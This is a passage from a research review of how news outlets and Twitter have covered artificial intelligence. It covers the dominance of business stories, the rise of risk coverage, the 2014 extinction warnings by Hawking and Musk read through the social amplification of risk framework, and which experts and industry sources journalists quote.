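Business is a leading subject of AI coverage in every country where researchers have looked closely. Chuan and colleagues found that it was the main topic of just over a third of the American articles they read, ahead of science and technology (about a quarter) and politics (an eighth). About two-thirds of the articles touched on it. The Reuters Institute found in *An Industry-Led Debate* that most British articles were tied to industry concerns. In Germany, Kieslich and colleagues used topic modelling, in which software groups words that often occur together and people then name the groups. Seven of their 25 topics concerned the economy, more than any other area, and the economic topics also received the most coverage. Brantner and Saurwein cite research with a similar result for the People's Daily, the newspaper of China's Communist Party.

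Newspapers in different countries differ more in what they cover alongside business. The study of the People's Daily found no critical discussion of AI's social and ethical effects. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) found the Washington Post more critical than Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, which presented AI as a source of economic growth and global influence. German newspapers also wrote about international competition, but often as a problem of economic policy, asking whether Germany and Europe could keep up with the United States and China.

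German political coverage of AI rose and fell with government decisions, especially the national strategy and European regulation. Reports on medical research and new treatments formed a separate topic, which Kieslich and colleagues classified under science rather than politics or ethics.

*Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* found that Chilean coverage before ChatGPT combined interest in AI's abilities with worries about jobs, governance and human identity. Later coverage dealt more with universities and cultural organisations using AI, and less with the regulation and privacy debates common in richer countries. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* compared newspapers in four countries and likewise found that British and American papers focused more on risks such as job losses than Chinese and Indian ones did. *The guarded engagement loop* describes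 a large study of headlines that found the same broad pattern, with outlets in the Global South putting more emphasis on innovation and less on ethics and privacy.

These results agree fairly well, but differences between two newspapers may not reflect differences between their countries. The Washington Post and the South China Morning Post also have different owners, readers and political pressures. Comparing a business newspaper in one country with a general one in another could produce a similar contrast.

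### Did coverage of risks grow too?

In Austria, the share of articles that mention a risk rose along with the volume of coverage. Brantner and Saurwein found at least one risk in 39% of all the articles they studied, but in about half of the articles in each year from 2015. The share of articles that held somebody responsible for a problem or its solution also grew, reaching about a quarter in 2018, compared with an average of 14% over the whole period.

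American newspapers showed a similar rise at the end of the decade. Chuan and colleagues found at least one risk in 48% of the articles they studied and at least one benefit in 53%. The share that touched on ethics rose from 8% in 2017 (about 10 articles) to 27% in 2018 (about 38). Even with so few articles, chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Coverage of threats was also at its highest in 2018, and the share of articles on politics and policy rose from 22% in 2016 to 37% in 2018. The jump in ethics coverage came in the same year as Mota's first turning point, but Chuan and colleagues did not test whether Cambridge Analytica caused the jump.

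Most of these articles were not about human extinction. The risks American newspapers mentioned most often were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and threats to privacy. Among the Austrian articles that mentioned any risk, 35% mentioned shortcomings, 22% lost jobs and 17% loss of human autonomy and control. That last group was 79 articles, or about 7% of all those Brantner and Saurwein coded.

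Chuan and colleagues also rated how specifically each article described a risk, on a three-point scale. Journalists were fairly specific about misuse, ethical problems and lost jobs, and vaguer about threats to human existence or technology running out of control. Even on ethics, most articles only raised a general question in the headline, introduction or last paragraph. So a rising count of articles that mention risk can include many that give little detail about it.

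In Germany, ethics and politics became more prominent in AI coverage during 2018, but the economic perspective regained importance when the pandemic reduced total coverage. The share of attention given to risks can therefore fall as well as rise.

### Languages and media that researchers have hardly measured

Studies that describe their coverage as global may still leave out most of the world's languages. Xian and colleagues collected 24,827 articles from 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023, using databases for every inhabited continent, and then removed everything that was not in English. Many of their international articles come from India and Britain. The collection also includes 3,076 items, about 12% of the total, from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. Treating the whole collection as journalism would therefore overstate how much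 reporters wrote.

Much of the research in other languages cannot show when coverage rose. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (Becerra and Paganoni, 2026) compares English- and Spanish-language news from 2018 onward. The Chilean study goes back further, but its six outlets enter the collection at different times between 2000 and 2014, so a count of all its articles would rise partly because outlets were added. *Public AI imaginaries* (Hansen, 2022) covers Danish newspapers and magazines from 1956 to 2021, a longer period than any of the other collections. But Hansen interpreted the arguments in 253 articles, about four a year, and did not set out to measure how much the press wrote about AI.

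Television is even harder to study, because researchers need transcripts or recordings and most news databases consist of printed or online text. The Austrian archive includes transcripts of daily news broadcasts, but Brantner and Saurwein's yearly figures combine them with newspapers and magazines. Kieslich and colleagues included German broadcasters only through their websites, whose content can differ from the evening broadcasts. These sites supplied 190 of the 4,968 articles, including 28 from the site of Tagesschau, the public broadcaster ARD's main news programme.

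*From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis, compared AI coverage on one American cable news network with coverage in three newspapers. Most of the stories and segments presented AI positively, and the two most common frames were social progress and science running out of control. The comparison was small, and one network is not enough to establish whether television began covering AI at the same time as newspapers.

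## What changed on Twitter in 2014?

Newspapers increased their coverage of AI over several years, but fear of existential risk from AI became common more abruptly on Twitter (now called X). Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and found that people there associated the risk of AI mostly with existential risk, an association that became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They traced it to experts who had taken public positions on AI, and concluded that these experts, rather than actual disasters, had so far driven the perception of AI risk.

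Neri and Cozman used the social amplification of risk framework to explain how a few statements could have such an effect. American researchers developed the framework in the 1980s, mainly with nuclear power and toxic waste in mind, to explain why the public reacts strongly to some dangers and hardly at all to others.

### How a society amplifies a risk

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why some risks that experts consider minor cause strong public concern and heavy economic damage. Technical analysts usually define a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. By that definition, a 1 in 100 chance of ten deaths is as bad as a 1 in a million chance of 100,000 deaths, since both come to 0.1 expected deaths. Most people also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether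 it could be catastrophic.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a leading example. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anyone. But the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, more opposition to nuclear power and less use of reactors around the world.

Kasperson and colleagues' explanation starts from communications theory, in which a source sends a signal to a transmitter, which alters it and sends it on to a receiver. With risks, the signal often comes from a physical event, such as an accident or the discovery of a leak. They called the people and organisations that pass the signal on "amplification stations". These include the scientists who assess the risk, the news media, campaign groups, public agencies, opinion leaders and circles of friends. Each station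 strengthens some parts of the message, weakens others and may add something new. It can change the signal both when interpreting it and when retelling it.

A message about a risk can contain a fact, an inference, a value judgement and a symbol. For example, a newspaper might report that a factory emits a certain amount of a pollutant each day, that this threatens people's health, that it exceeds the permitted level, and that the factory belongs to "big business". Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful way to change a message's effect. People also pay more attention to an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates than to a press release from the nuclear industry. A prestigious source can make up for a message's lack of factual content, at least for a while.

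Heavy coverage of a danger draws attention to it even when the stories are accurate and balanced, and reassuring statements may not undo the alarm. Kasperson and colleagues cited the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Dramatic details make a risk easier to remember, and public disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands it.

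People who receive the message notice only a fraction of the signals that reach them, and they use rules of thumb to draw conclusions. They relate these conclusions to their own values, check them against the views of friends and colleagues, and then decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it. Political groups may take up the issue, and their members then tend to interpret new information in line with the group's position. A place or technology can also acquire a stigma, so that people avoid it.

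How much concern an event causes depends largely on what it seems to reveal about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues called its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little concern beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains, but a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause great concern, because it suggests that nobody fully controls the technology and that worse could follow. Some events with a high signal value harm nobody directly. For instance, when an official resigns on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that those in charge are hiding the danger.

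The public response leads to secondary effects, such as new regulations, political pressure, higher insurance costs and a loss of trust in institutions. People react to these effects in turn, so the consequences spread further. In one case, Switzerland ordered 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese to be burned because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by over 25%.

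Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts, so amplification in this sense does not mean exaggeration. They argued that a strong public reaction can correct a technical assessment that leaves out important kinds of harm. They also included the opposite case, attenuation, in which people show little interest in a serious, well-documented hazard such as smoking or radon gas in houses.

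They described their framework as "fledgling" and asked for tests. *Social amplification of risk*, an early test with nearly the same title, examined 128 hazard events and concluded that social processes substantially shape their consequences, in ways that depend systematically on the type of risk. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the retelling amplified the risk. Neither test was about AI. The framework has so many stations and mechanisms that it can describe almost any public alarm after the fact, so applying it convincingly to AI requires evidence of who changed the message and how.

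### The warnings of 2014

Some of that evidence comes from the wording of the warnings and of the news stories about them. The first warning in the series was a comment on the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence*, written by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Huffington Post had published a version by 22 April 2014, when the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quoted from it. The better-known version, *Stephen Hawking*, appeared in The Independent on 1 May, according to *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023).

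The four scientists wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". But they called the potential benefits huge, and hoped that AI would help to end war, disease and poverty. They described autonomous weapons as a near-term problem and economic disruption as a medium-term one. They then turned to machines that could repeatedly improve their own design and might outsmart financial markets, scientists and political leaders. Their main complaint was that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was seriously studying these issues. They named four of these institutes, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. According to Moss (2014), writing on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty, Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on that centre's advisory board.

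The message became simpler and darker as others passed it on. The Independent's headline named only Hawking, although Russell was the only AI researcher among the four authors. By 5 May the Huffington Post had run a piece titled "Stephen Hawking is terrified of artificial intelligence", which Neri and Cozman list among their references. The earlier blog post had already put Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, in its title, though the Independent article does not mention it.

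Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that summer, argues that machines far more intelligent than humans could pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Nerlich quotes a passage in which Bostrom compares humans facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". In early August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Twitter limited messages to 140 characters at the time, so Musk's followers saw the comparison with nuclear weapons without the book's long argument.

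Musk went further at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on Friday 24 October. He said that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to humanity, and compared its developers to a man in a story who summons a demon and is sure he can control it. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) covered the remark on Time's website, based on a Washington Post report, and Fortune republished the article the following Monday. The article also reported Musk's call for international regulation of AI, which the headline omitted.

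Some people in the computer industry objected. On 14 November Edge.org, a website for discussions among scientists and other intellectuals, published a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called "The Myth of AI". Five days later Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, invited Musk to dinner at his home with two leading researchers from the company's new AI laboratory. Zuckerberg thought Musk was behaving like an alarmist, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018).

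Hawking's most famous warning came on 2 December. The BBC asked him about a new system he was trying out to help him speak, built by Intel with help from the British company Swiftkey. Because the system used a basic form of AI, the conversation turned to the future of AI. Hawking said that the primitive forms developed so far had been very useful, but that "full artificial intelligence" could "spell the end of the human race". By "full" he meant AI that could match or surpass humans. The BBC's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, left out that word, so readers could easily think he was talking about the AI they already had.

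Radio New Zealand published its own version, *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014), at 9:56 the next morning, when it was still the evening of 2 December in London. Imperial College London published a reply by one of its AI researchers, Murray Shanahan, and introduced it by repeating the BBC's account of the warning at length. Anyone who replied to Hawking publicly had to tell readers what he had said, which spread the warning further. This is one reason disputes tend to increase the amount of information about a risk. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes a debate that took place largely on blogs and in the popular press, where headlines predicted either doom or a reprieve from it.

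In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded, published an open letter on research priorities for AI, calling for work on making AI systems reliable and beneficial as well as more capable. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did many AI researchers, and its tone was much calmer than that of earlier warnings. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research the same month. A second open letter, published that July, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. People sometimes confuse the two letters. Nerlich, for example, writes that 2015 "began" with the letter on weapons, although the newspaper article she quotes dates from August.

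Galanos (2019) also begins his history of warnings about AI in 2014. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, he follows them to 2018 and questions how much the people who issued them knew about AI.

### What Twitter users took "AI risk" to mean

The dates fit Neri and Cozman's account, though only roughly. Musk spoke at MIT and Hawking spoke to the BBC in the fourth quarter of 2014, just before fear of extinction became popular on Twitter. But the Independent article had appeared five months before that quarter began, and Musk's tweet about nuclear weapons two months before. Either these earlier warnings had little effect on Twitter, or their effect built up gradually. Quarterly data also cannot separate Musk's influence from Hawking's. Hawking was unusually prominent in those months because *The Theory of Everything*, a film about his life, reached American cinemas in November.

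Neri and Cozman used "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom, to mean only threats of extinction, which is closer to what most readers would understand by "the end of the human race". Their finding concerns what people had in mind when they connected AI with risk, and does not mean that most tweets about AI were fearful. *Tweeting AI* (2018), a study of over two million tweets, found that people wrote about AI more positively than was usual on Twitter, and that the general public was more positive than experts. Both can be correct, because extinction can dominate the tweets that mention a risk and still be rare among all tweets about AI.

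The emphasis on extinction set Twitter apart from newspapers. In Austrian and American articles of the same period, the most common risks were the technology's shortcomings and job losses. The format may explain part of the difference, since a journalist has room to describe a faulty product, while a frightening sentence by a famous person fits easily into a tweet.

Newspapers seem to have taken up the subject later than Twitter users did. Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for articles that mention both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear increase only from about 2017. Among about 200 articles from British newspapers, the earliest was from 2007, and Musk's name appeared more often from 2015. But neither Musk nor Hawking used the phrase "existential risk" in the remarks that made headlines in 2014, so her search may have missed much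 of that year's coverage. The two- to three-year gap between Twitter and the newspapers may therefore be partly due to a difference in vocabulary.

Neri and Cozman also looked at risks unrelated to human survival, such as sex robots. Some feminists oppose these because they expect the robots to increase discrimination against women, and some religious conservatives oppose them as hedonism. Their references also cover job losses to computers, autonomous weapons and two failures in automated trading. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. In August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage firm Knight Capital sent a flood of unintended orders to the stock market.

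The trading failures caused real losses, but the association between AI and risk became popular on Twitter only years later. This delay is consistent with Neri and Cozman's view that experts mattered more than disasters. It may also reflect the words people used, because reports on such failures usually blamed "algorithms" or "computer trading" rather than AI. Testing whether warnings had more influence than accidents would require comparing them directly.

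### Institutes, companies and governments

Neri and Cozman list new companies, new institutes and a White House policy initiative among the secondary effects of the warnings, and note that such effects can be good or neutral as well as harmful. The founding of OpenAI in December 2015 is a strong example. According to a Financial Times article from that month, which Nerlich quotes, Musk and the investor Peter Thiel were worried about AI, so they and others announced a $1 billion project to develop it for the benefit of humanity.

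The case is weaker for the institutes that study existential risk, because all four that Hawking and his co-authors named in May 2014 existed before the article appeared. Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute since 2005, and the Cambridge centre attracted so much attention at its launch in 2012 that, as Nerlich recalls, some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies". These institutes helped to produce the warnings of 2014 and may well have gained money and staff as a result, as the Future of Life Institute did from Musk.

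The White House initiative is harder to judge. It led to an October 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which Neri and Cozman cite. The report dealt mostly with jobs, fairness, safety and regulation, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy. Fear of extinction may have helped put AI on the government's agenda, but advances in the technology would also have given officials a reason to study it, even if Musk and Hawking had said nothing.

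Governments took nearly two years to respond in that case, but in September 2026 American politicians reacted to a warning within days. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Zeteo, he posted on a Tuesday and was on CNN explaining his views by Wednesday night. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours, and that politicians of both parties responded.

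Coxon's resignation resembles that of an official who leaves for reasons of conscience, which Kasperson and colleagues described in 1988 as an event with high signal value. Other researchers at Anthropic then supported him publicly. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Kasperson and colleagues had also noted that people are more likely to believe a claim when several sources repeat it. Hawking had no inside knowledge of an AI company, and the danger he described to the BBC was distant. By 2026 politicians were hearing from people who built the systems and expected the danger soon, so the faster response is weak evidence that social media had become more powerful.

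### How well do tweets measure public fear?

During the period Neri and Cozman studied, Twitter grew from about 30 million monthly users in early 2010 to 288 million at the end of 2014. Even an unchanging level of concern would therefore have produced many more tweets about AI risk, which makes the early years hard to compare with the later ones unless researchers use shares instead of raw counts. This growth cannot explain a sudden change at the end of 2014, however, because user numbers rose by less than 2% between the third and fourth quarters of that year.

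A more serious problem is that Twitter users were not typical of the public, and a few of them wrote most of the tweets. The two million tweets in *Tweeting AI* came from just over 40,000 users, an average of around 50 each. People who post about AI that often are likely to work with it, invest in it or follow it closely, and they would have heard of Bostrom's book and Musk's remarks sooner than most. Reposts are also hard to interpret. If 10,000 people repost one sentence by Musk, a researcher can count that as one message that many people found interesting or as 10,000 expressions of concern, although some of those people may have shared it to make fun of him.

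Comparing tweets with surveys can help show whether Twitter reflects public opinion. *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) combined about 7.5 million tweets from 2018 to 2021 with surveys of roughly 1,000 people at the beginning and end of that period. It found constant concern about AI, including a worry that services would become dehumanised. It dealt mainly with privacy, cybersecurity and trust in government, so it does not test whether the public shared the fear of extinction expressed on Twitter. No comparable pair of surveys exists for the months before and after the warnings of 2014, so the Twitter data are good evidence that some highly engaged people changed what they discussed, but only weak evidence that the public changed its beliefs.

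Neri developed the argument about experts in a book, *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), written partly with Veridiana Domingos Cordeiro. It places the lectures of Hawking and Musk in a longer history of comics, films and television, and explores whether fear of AI is universal or mainly Western. Neri and Cordeiro call the media and experts the "backbone" of risk amplification, and discuss the spread of TED talks, which gave many experts an online audience. They also examine Japan, where people have long been fond of robots.

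*Book Review* (2021), a personal blog post by a reader who works with risk research, disagreed with the emphasis on experts. The reviewer argued that people also form opinions from their own experience of AI and from scandals such as the one over Cambridge Analytica. The reviewer also doubted that people actively look for expert opinions, and thought that ordinary social media users amplify risks very effectively themselves. Kasperson and colleagues would have agreed with much of this, since they counted personal experience as a source of signals and every recipient of a message as an amplification station. A famous person may set off widespread concern, but that still depends on thousands of people choosing to repeat the message.

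Neri and Cozman left open how and why laypeople amplify particular risks. They said that showing how the message spread in 2014 would require a network analysis, which they left for further research. This would reconstruct who saw and reposted whose messages. If most of the users who began to write about extinction that winter had first shared something by Musk or Hawking, or followed people who had, the case for the experts' influence would be much stronger. Users with no such connection may have been reacting to something else, such as a film, a newspaper article or progress in AI itself.

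## Who speaks in coverage of AI?

Neri and Cozman credited experts with making existential risk a popular topic on Twitter, but the two most famous people to speak about it in 2014, Hawking and Musk, were a physicist and an entrepreneur. Whether experts raised the alarm about AI depends on what "expert" means. It can mean someone who builds AI systems, studies their effects on society, or assesses dangerous technologies in general, and few people do all three.

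### Warnings from outside the field

Galanos reserves the word "expert" for people with technical knowledge of AI, and calls Hawking, Musk and others like them "expanding experts". Their expertise in their own fields is undeniable, but Galanos considers their knowledge of AI questionable. Most readers cannot check claims about AI themselves, so they may trust what a physicist says about it because the physicist is right about black holes.

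*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos's (2023) doctoral thesis, traces the exchange of warnings about AI in the press from 2014 to 2018. New research institutes gave the speakers more occasions to issue such warnings. Galanos notes that Hawking, for instance, warned of a catastrophic future at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The thesis also lists Nick Bostrom's roles at that centre and three other institutes that study AI's long-term risks. When several institutes share an adviser, their warnings are not fully independent.

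Galanos then traces the warnings into policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States, and finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. Galanos recommends that governments include them in policymaking, and that researchers study the networks between prominent commentators and the new institutes.

A reference to Hawking in a parliamentary report shows that its authors had noticed him, but it doesn't prove that he influenced policy, since they might have made the same recommendations anyway. Galanos's thesis concludes that governments have since come to treat AI as a narrow technical field, with little or no connection to the old ambition of replicating intelligence. The famous commentators may therefore have done more to put AI on the agenda than to decide what governments did about it.

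Hawking has remained an authority since his death in 2018, though. At a later hearing of the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, the opening remarks included one of his warnings, before the two expert witnesses spoke.

For the thesis, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists based in Britain. They disagreed about what AI is, and some doubted that anyone could define it. They said hype might harm their research by leading people to expect more than the specialists could deliver, or to fear more than was warranted. Many also admitted they sometimes had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. Replacing celebrities with technical specialists would therefore bring more knowledge of AI into coverage but would not remove the incentive to exaggerate.

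In a 2019 talk, *AI hype and experts*, Galanos extended the criticism to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, arguing that the book relied on data from people of doubtful expertise. Galanos was probably referring to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey that Bostrom carried out with the philosopher Vincent Müller before the book appeared. Of the 170 people who gave their discipline, 107 chose computer science, 20 philosophy and 14 psychology or cognitive science. They rated their own expertise in technical AI work at 6.26 on average, on a scale from 0 to 9. More than a third came from outside computer science, which partly supports Galanos's complaint. Most were computer scientists, though it is not obvious that writing software qualifies someone to predict when machines will match humans.

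### The researchers who also warned

From the beginning, some of the people who issued warnings were leading AI researchers. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, helped write the Independent article of May 2014, although the headline named only Hawking.

The objection to "expanding experts" weakened in 2023, when several founders of deep learning joined those warning about AI's risks. Yoshua Bengio and Russell signed the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, alongside Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had made modern AI possible, also signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

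The Center for AI Safety, which published that statement, sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is in the first group because he worked as an AI researcher. Sam Altman, the head of its competitor OpenAI, is in the second, as is Bill Gates. The categories don't account for commercial interests, which are much the same for Amodei and Altman.

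Even the most distinguished AI researchers disagree about superintelligence and its risks, so politicians who want to "listen to the experts" have to decide which ones. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who considers superintelligence a distant prospect. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one speaker cited Hinton for the view that it is close and LeCun for the view that it is not (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who call for strong safeguards, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru among the critics who have argued against the existential-risk narrative in popular media.

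Judging the risks of AI also takes more than technical knowledge. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) sets out a simple safety rule: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before it can safely be ignored. A 1% chance of a crash is acceptable for a website but not for a plane. An AI researcher may therefore be right that a catastrophe is unlikely but wrong to dismiss the danger. Price, a philosopher, thought that well-qualified commentators on AI often made this mistake. He is not a neutral observer, since he helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

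Researchers' employers seem to affect their views as well. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about AI systems that could take over AI research and improve themselves. All the participants from leading AI companies took such scenarios seriously and said their colleagues regularly discussed them. University researchers were more sceptical, and one participant called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia". Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections to rapid progress proved wrong. But they acknowledged that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, so a journalist who asks a company for an expert opinion is more likely to reach a believer.

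Journalists still quote some of the old names as well as the new ones. *Is the clock ticking on AI?*, a May 2024 article from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reported a call for action by renowned AI experts but opened with a remark by Musk about jobs.

### Company news in Britain

Most coverage of AI is about subjects other than extinction and features different people. The Reuters Institute study *An Industry-Led Debate*, by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and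 brain preservation. The outlets also regularly covered start-ups, investments and promotional events.

Industry supplied 33% of the sources, most of them chief executives or other senior managers. Academics made up 17%. Industry sources outnumbered government sources by six to one, so government supplied between 5% and 6%. The press release describes the 33% as a share of articles, but the researchers counted individual sources. An article that quotes one executive and two professors has an industry source, but only a third of its sources are from industry.

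Industry also influenced how articles presented AI. They often described AI products as the answer to public problems, from cancer to renewable energy, and journalists rarely asked whether another solution might work better. Brennen and his co-authors argued that this made AI look like a private commercial matter and obscured what governments could do about it. Ethics received attention mainly from left-leaning outlets, which wrote about discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy, while right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics.

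### Which academics do journalists call?

Academics could balance the companies' claims, but the best-known ones often work for companies too. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) identified the 150 most cited AI researchers with academic email addresses in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. They searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for the researchers' names, as far back as 1980.

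In each country, the ten researchers with the most news mentions accounted for at least 70% of the total, while more than half of the 150 researchers had never been mentioned. Being highly cited made no detectable difference to how often researchers appeared in the news. The ten most cited researchers in Britain received 7.5% of the news mentions there, and the ten most cited in the United States received 3.6%.

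Ties to industry mattered much more.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with industry ties, out of 150 | 20 | 29 |
| Their share of academic citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |

These figures imply that in Britain the average researcher with industry ties received about eight times as many mentions as the average researcher without them. In the United States the ratio was about eleven. A statistical model that also accounted for citations, field, gender and career length gave much higher ratios, about 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States. Brennen and colleagues warned that the model's estimates were very uncertain. When a few researchers receive most of the mentions, moving one or two of them from one group to the other can change the result a lot.

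Industry ties could also be either a cause or a result of a researcher's prominence. Large companies have press offices that promote their researchers, and one British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. But companies also hire academics who are already prominent. Another journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory.

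Reporters' working habits help explain why so few names come up. Finding a new source takes time, and the new person may not say anything usable, so reporters on a deadline call someone who has already given them a good quote. Some take quotations from other outlets' articles or from press releases, which one tabloid reporter called "bridging the line with stealing". Once a researcher has appeared in one article, other journalists are likely to repeat the name, which gives quotable researchers an early advantage.

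Of the 300 researchers, 18 (6%) were women, and they received 6.7% of the mentions. The study covered only Britain and the United States, so it left out Hinton and Bengio, who held their university posts in Canada.

### Journalists as speakers

Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) concluded in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* that Canadian journalists gave little room to critical voices. Canada had famous AI researchers, and its government launched a national AI strategy in 2017 and has committed more than $1 billion in public money to the field. A reporter could therefore quote only people with a stake in AI's success, even with sources from a company, a university and the government. A larger report in French by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, *Entraîner l'actualité*, covers Canadian news from 2012 to 2021.

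*Freezing out*, an academic article by Dandurand and co-authors, described AI in the established media as a "cold controversy", in which researchers were arguing about the technology's harms but the news usually did not report their arguments. The Canadian and British findings agree on this. Nielsen, who worked on the British study, later described the coverage as industry-led and generally positive in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, where he cited such research against the impression that alarming stories dominate the news.

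Counting quoted sources leaves out journalists, who speak most in any newspaper. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) therefore recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI, including the article's author. They examined one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, from November 2020 to November 2022. Eleven trained coders found 6,841 such interpretations, or frames, in 1,588 articles. The frames in the last two columns presented AI as a revolutionary breakthrough ("euphoric") or as a threat that could escape human control or bring about humanity's downfall ("apocalyptic").

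| Speaker | Share of all frames | Euphoric, as a share of the group's frames | Apocalyptic, as a share of the group's frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Business | 13.4% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Science | 11.5% | 12.3% | 2.7% |
| Civil society | 8.6% | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| Politics | 3.2% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| Military and courts | 0.7% | 10.6% | 12.8% |

Journalists supplied nearly two-thirds of the frames. Business supplied 36% of the rest, close to its 33% share in the British study, and science supplied 31%, well above the 17% share that academics had there. The difference suggests that business did not dominate everywhere as clearly as it did in Britain in 2018. It does not show that scientists had gained influence, because the studies counted different things in different countries.

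Civil society, which includes campaign groups, ordinary citizens and experts who are not scientists, was the most critical of the larger groups. The high figure for the military and courts is based on six frames out of 47. Politicians said little, but when they did speak, they were about three times as likely as journalists to discuss regulation and public responsibility. Ethics was the least common of the six main frames. Zai and colleagues suggested that journalists could make it more common by consulting more philosophers, social scientists and lawyers.

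They also used software to identify the speakers, and the result was very different. Politicians came first, at 33%, and journalists made up only 15%. The program counted people and organisations named as the subject of a sentence. In "The minister visited a robotics laboratory", it would count the minister, who has said nothing, and miss the reporter, whose name does not appear in the text. Automated studies of "who speaks" may therefore be measuring whom journalists write about.

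*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek and colleagues, 2026) analysed 208 articles published in a single year by three US newspapers, the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The tone was generally cautious, but it was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. This fits the idea that outside sources temper a company's claims. Yet journalists may also choose their sources to suit the story. A reporter may cover a product launch after speaking only to the manufacturer, but will probably look for critics when a product has harmed someone. Articles that quote outside sources would then be less positive even if those sources had no effect on the reporter.

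### Experts and the public on social media

On social media, journalists don't choose who speaks, so researchers have to decide for themselves which users are experts. The first version of *Tweeting AI*, by Lydia Manikonda and colleagues, compared 33,000 ordinary users who wrote about AI in February 2017 with 30 "experts" from a list of "AI Influencers" compiled at IBM. The list included accomplished researchers such as Alec Radford of OpenAI, but also Musk, the writer Martin Ford and several entrepreneurs. Musk therefore counts as an AI expert in this study, while Galanos treats him as a prime example of a non-expert.

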